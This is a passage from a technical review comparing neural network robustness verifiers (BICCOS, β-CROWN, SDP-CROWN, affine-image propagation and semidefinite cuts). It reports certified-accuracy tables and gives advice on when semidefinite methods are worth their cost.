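| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 47.5% (6.4 s) | 49.0% (10.1 s) | 54.5% (17.8 s) |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 competition | 84.0% | 59.5% (15.5 s) | 59.5% (19.3 s) | 62.5% (13.6 s) |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 competition | 78.5% | 67.5% (28.9 s) | 67.0% (31.6 s) | 70.0% (16.3 s) |

On the first three networks, BICCOS closes 82%, 57% and 40% of the distance from β-CROWN to the upper limit, so cuts help this kind of verifier too. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters, the mixed-integer cuts add nothing, and BICCOS closes 12% and 23% of the distance.

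CNN-B-Adv appears to be the CIFAR-10 network on which SDP-FO certified 32.8% of images, with up to three hours per query. BICCOS certifies 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, in seconds. The two tests may have used different images, but that would not explain such a large difference.

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares complete verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, held in Lisbon. The organizers run every tool on standard cloud hardware, using settings that its developers provide. α,β-CROWN, the toolkit that includes BICCOS, won in 2024. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that this was the fourth consecutive victory for Huan Zhang's team. Because the competition compares whole tools, it does not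 isolate the effect of one kind of cut. None of the tools that Zhou and colleagues list from recent competitions relies on a large semidefinite program.

### Semidefinite bounds without a large program

For perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, branch and bound is much weaker. Bound propagation encloses the input ball in a box before it builds its linear bounds. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

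Chiu and colleagues designed SDP-CROWN to remove this loss. Bound propagation replaces a layer's contribution $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with a linear lower bound $g^\top z + h$ that holds on the box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope $g$ and raises the offset $h$ as far as a small semidefinite relaxation over the ball allows. The dual of that relaxation has a formula with a single extra parameter per layer, so no semidefinite solver is necessary. For a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero, the two offsets are

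$$h_{\text{box}} = -\rho\,\|\min(g,0)\|_1, \qquad h_{\text{ball}} = -\rho\,\|\min(g,0)\|_2 .$$

For example, both methods bound $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ from below on the unit ball using the slope $g = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and $g^\top z$ is at least $-0.707$ there. Adding the box offset of $-1$ gives a lower bound of $-1.707$, while adding the ball offset of $-0.707$ gives $-1.414$, the true minimum.

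SDP-CROWN works best on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. On other networks, it loses information between layers. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses this in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. If two pre-activations are almost equal for every allowed input, the true set of values is thin and diagonal, but the enclosure also contains points where one is large and the other is small.

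The 2026 method of Chiu and colleagues, affine-image propagation, keeps the tilted set by describing it as $\{Wx + b\}$ for $x$ in the previous layer's ellipsoid. The certificate then requires $\sigma I - M$ to be positive semidefinite, where $M$ is a dense matrix built from the weights and multipliers. Checking this exactly would be slow, so the method uses a stronger condition on each row:

$$\sigma \;\ge\; M_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i} \frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}| \quad\text{for every } i, \text{ and } \sigma \ge 0.$$

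Any positive scaling factors $l_i$ make this condition sufficient, so the bound is sound. The method tunes them to make the bound as tight as possible. It also optimizes the slope $g$, which SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN, a bound-propagation method without branching.

The table shows four of the 14 networks in the 2026 comparison. The first two have small Lipschitz constants.

| Network and Euclidean radius | PGD accuracy | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
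|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 50.5% | 40.5% (58 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |

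ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, which makes it far too large for a full semidefinite program. Even a crude certificate that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants certifies 47.5% of images on this network, compared with 6% for BICCOS. On CNN-A-Adv, the same certificate certifies no images, and affine-image propagation with branching falls 14.5 percentage points short of the PGD limit.

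The fully connected MNIST network is small enough for Chiu and Zhang's low-rank semidefinite method. In the 2025 SDP-CROWN paper, that method certified 53% of images at 0.3 hours per image, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% at 2.5 seconds per image. The full relaxation is clearly tighter. However, according to the 2026 paper, which reports using the same radii and settings, only 50.5% of images withstand an attack on this network. The share of images certified cannot exceed the share that withstand an attack, so if both papers used the same network and images, either the 53% or the 50.5% is wrong, or both are.

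The new method also has a version for pixel-by-pixel perturbations, but Chiu and colleagues tested only Euclidean ones. Their results therefore do not show whether the method could replace product constraints on 6×100.

### When semidefinite cuts are worth trying

For pixel-by-pixel perturbations, the 2023 branching paper compares β-CROWN directly with LayerSDP. The last column adds the best published result with semidefinite cuts.

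| Network | PGD accuracy | β-CROWN | LayerSDP | Best with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 94% | 88% (8 s) | 91% (2,036 s) | 94%, products |
| Trained with a linear relaxation | 80% | 80% (0.1 s) | 80% (260 s) | 80% |
| Trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 76% (65 s) | 84% (6,643 s) | 84% |
| 6×100 | 91% | 78% (238 s) | 75% (1,034 s) | 90%, products |
| 9×100 | 86% | 69% (461 s) | 35% (446 s) | 70%, products |
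| 6×200 | 96% | 84% (190 s) | 92% (3,180 s) | 94%, iterative |
| 3×20, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 17% (0.3 s) | 17% (3,663 s) | 18%, branching or iterative |

The cuts turn a deficit against β-CROWN into a large lead only on 6×100, where the lead is 12 images. On 6×200 and the network trained with a gradient bound, LayerSDP already certifies eight more images than β-CROWN without any new cuts. On the CIFAR-10 network, branching certifies one more image than β-CROWN but takes over 17,000 times as long, although β-CROWN used a GPU.

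These leads may have shrunk. The β-CROWN results date from 2023, and BICCOS has since improved on β-CROWN on every benchmark in its own comparison. Zhou and colleagues did not test it on 6×100 or 9×100, so a user should run a current branch-and-bound verifier before starting on semidefinite cuts.

Running the faster verifier first also saves time. On 6×100, 91 images withstand the attack, and β-CROWN leaves 13 of them undecided. At the published average of 3,297 seconds per image, trying the product constraints on those 13 would take about 12 hours, compared with about 92 hours for all 100 images. The 13 may be harder than average, so 12 hours is probably an underestimate.

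Semidefinite cuts are therefore most promising when branch and bound has run out of time, an hour or more per image is acceptable, and the network is fully connected with at most about a thousand neurons left after the inactive ones are removed. They are also more likely to succeed when the LayerSDP bound is close to zero, because the shortfall is small. For large convolutional networks, BICCOS is more practical. For Euclidean perturbations, affine-image propagation with branching is the better method to try first. On the small MNIST network it is within one point of the PGD limit, so further cuts could gain almost nothing.

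The property being verified can also be a reason to use a semidefinite program. Batten and colleagues note that these programs easily handle quadratic constraints on the input, and the 2023 branching paper adds quadratic constraints on the output. The lifted matrix already has entries for the products in such constraints, as long as the multiplied variables share a block. A verifier that propagates only linear bounds would first have to approximate those products.
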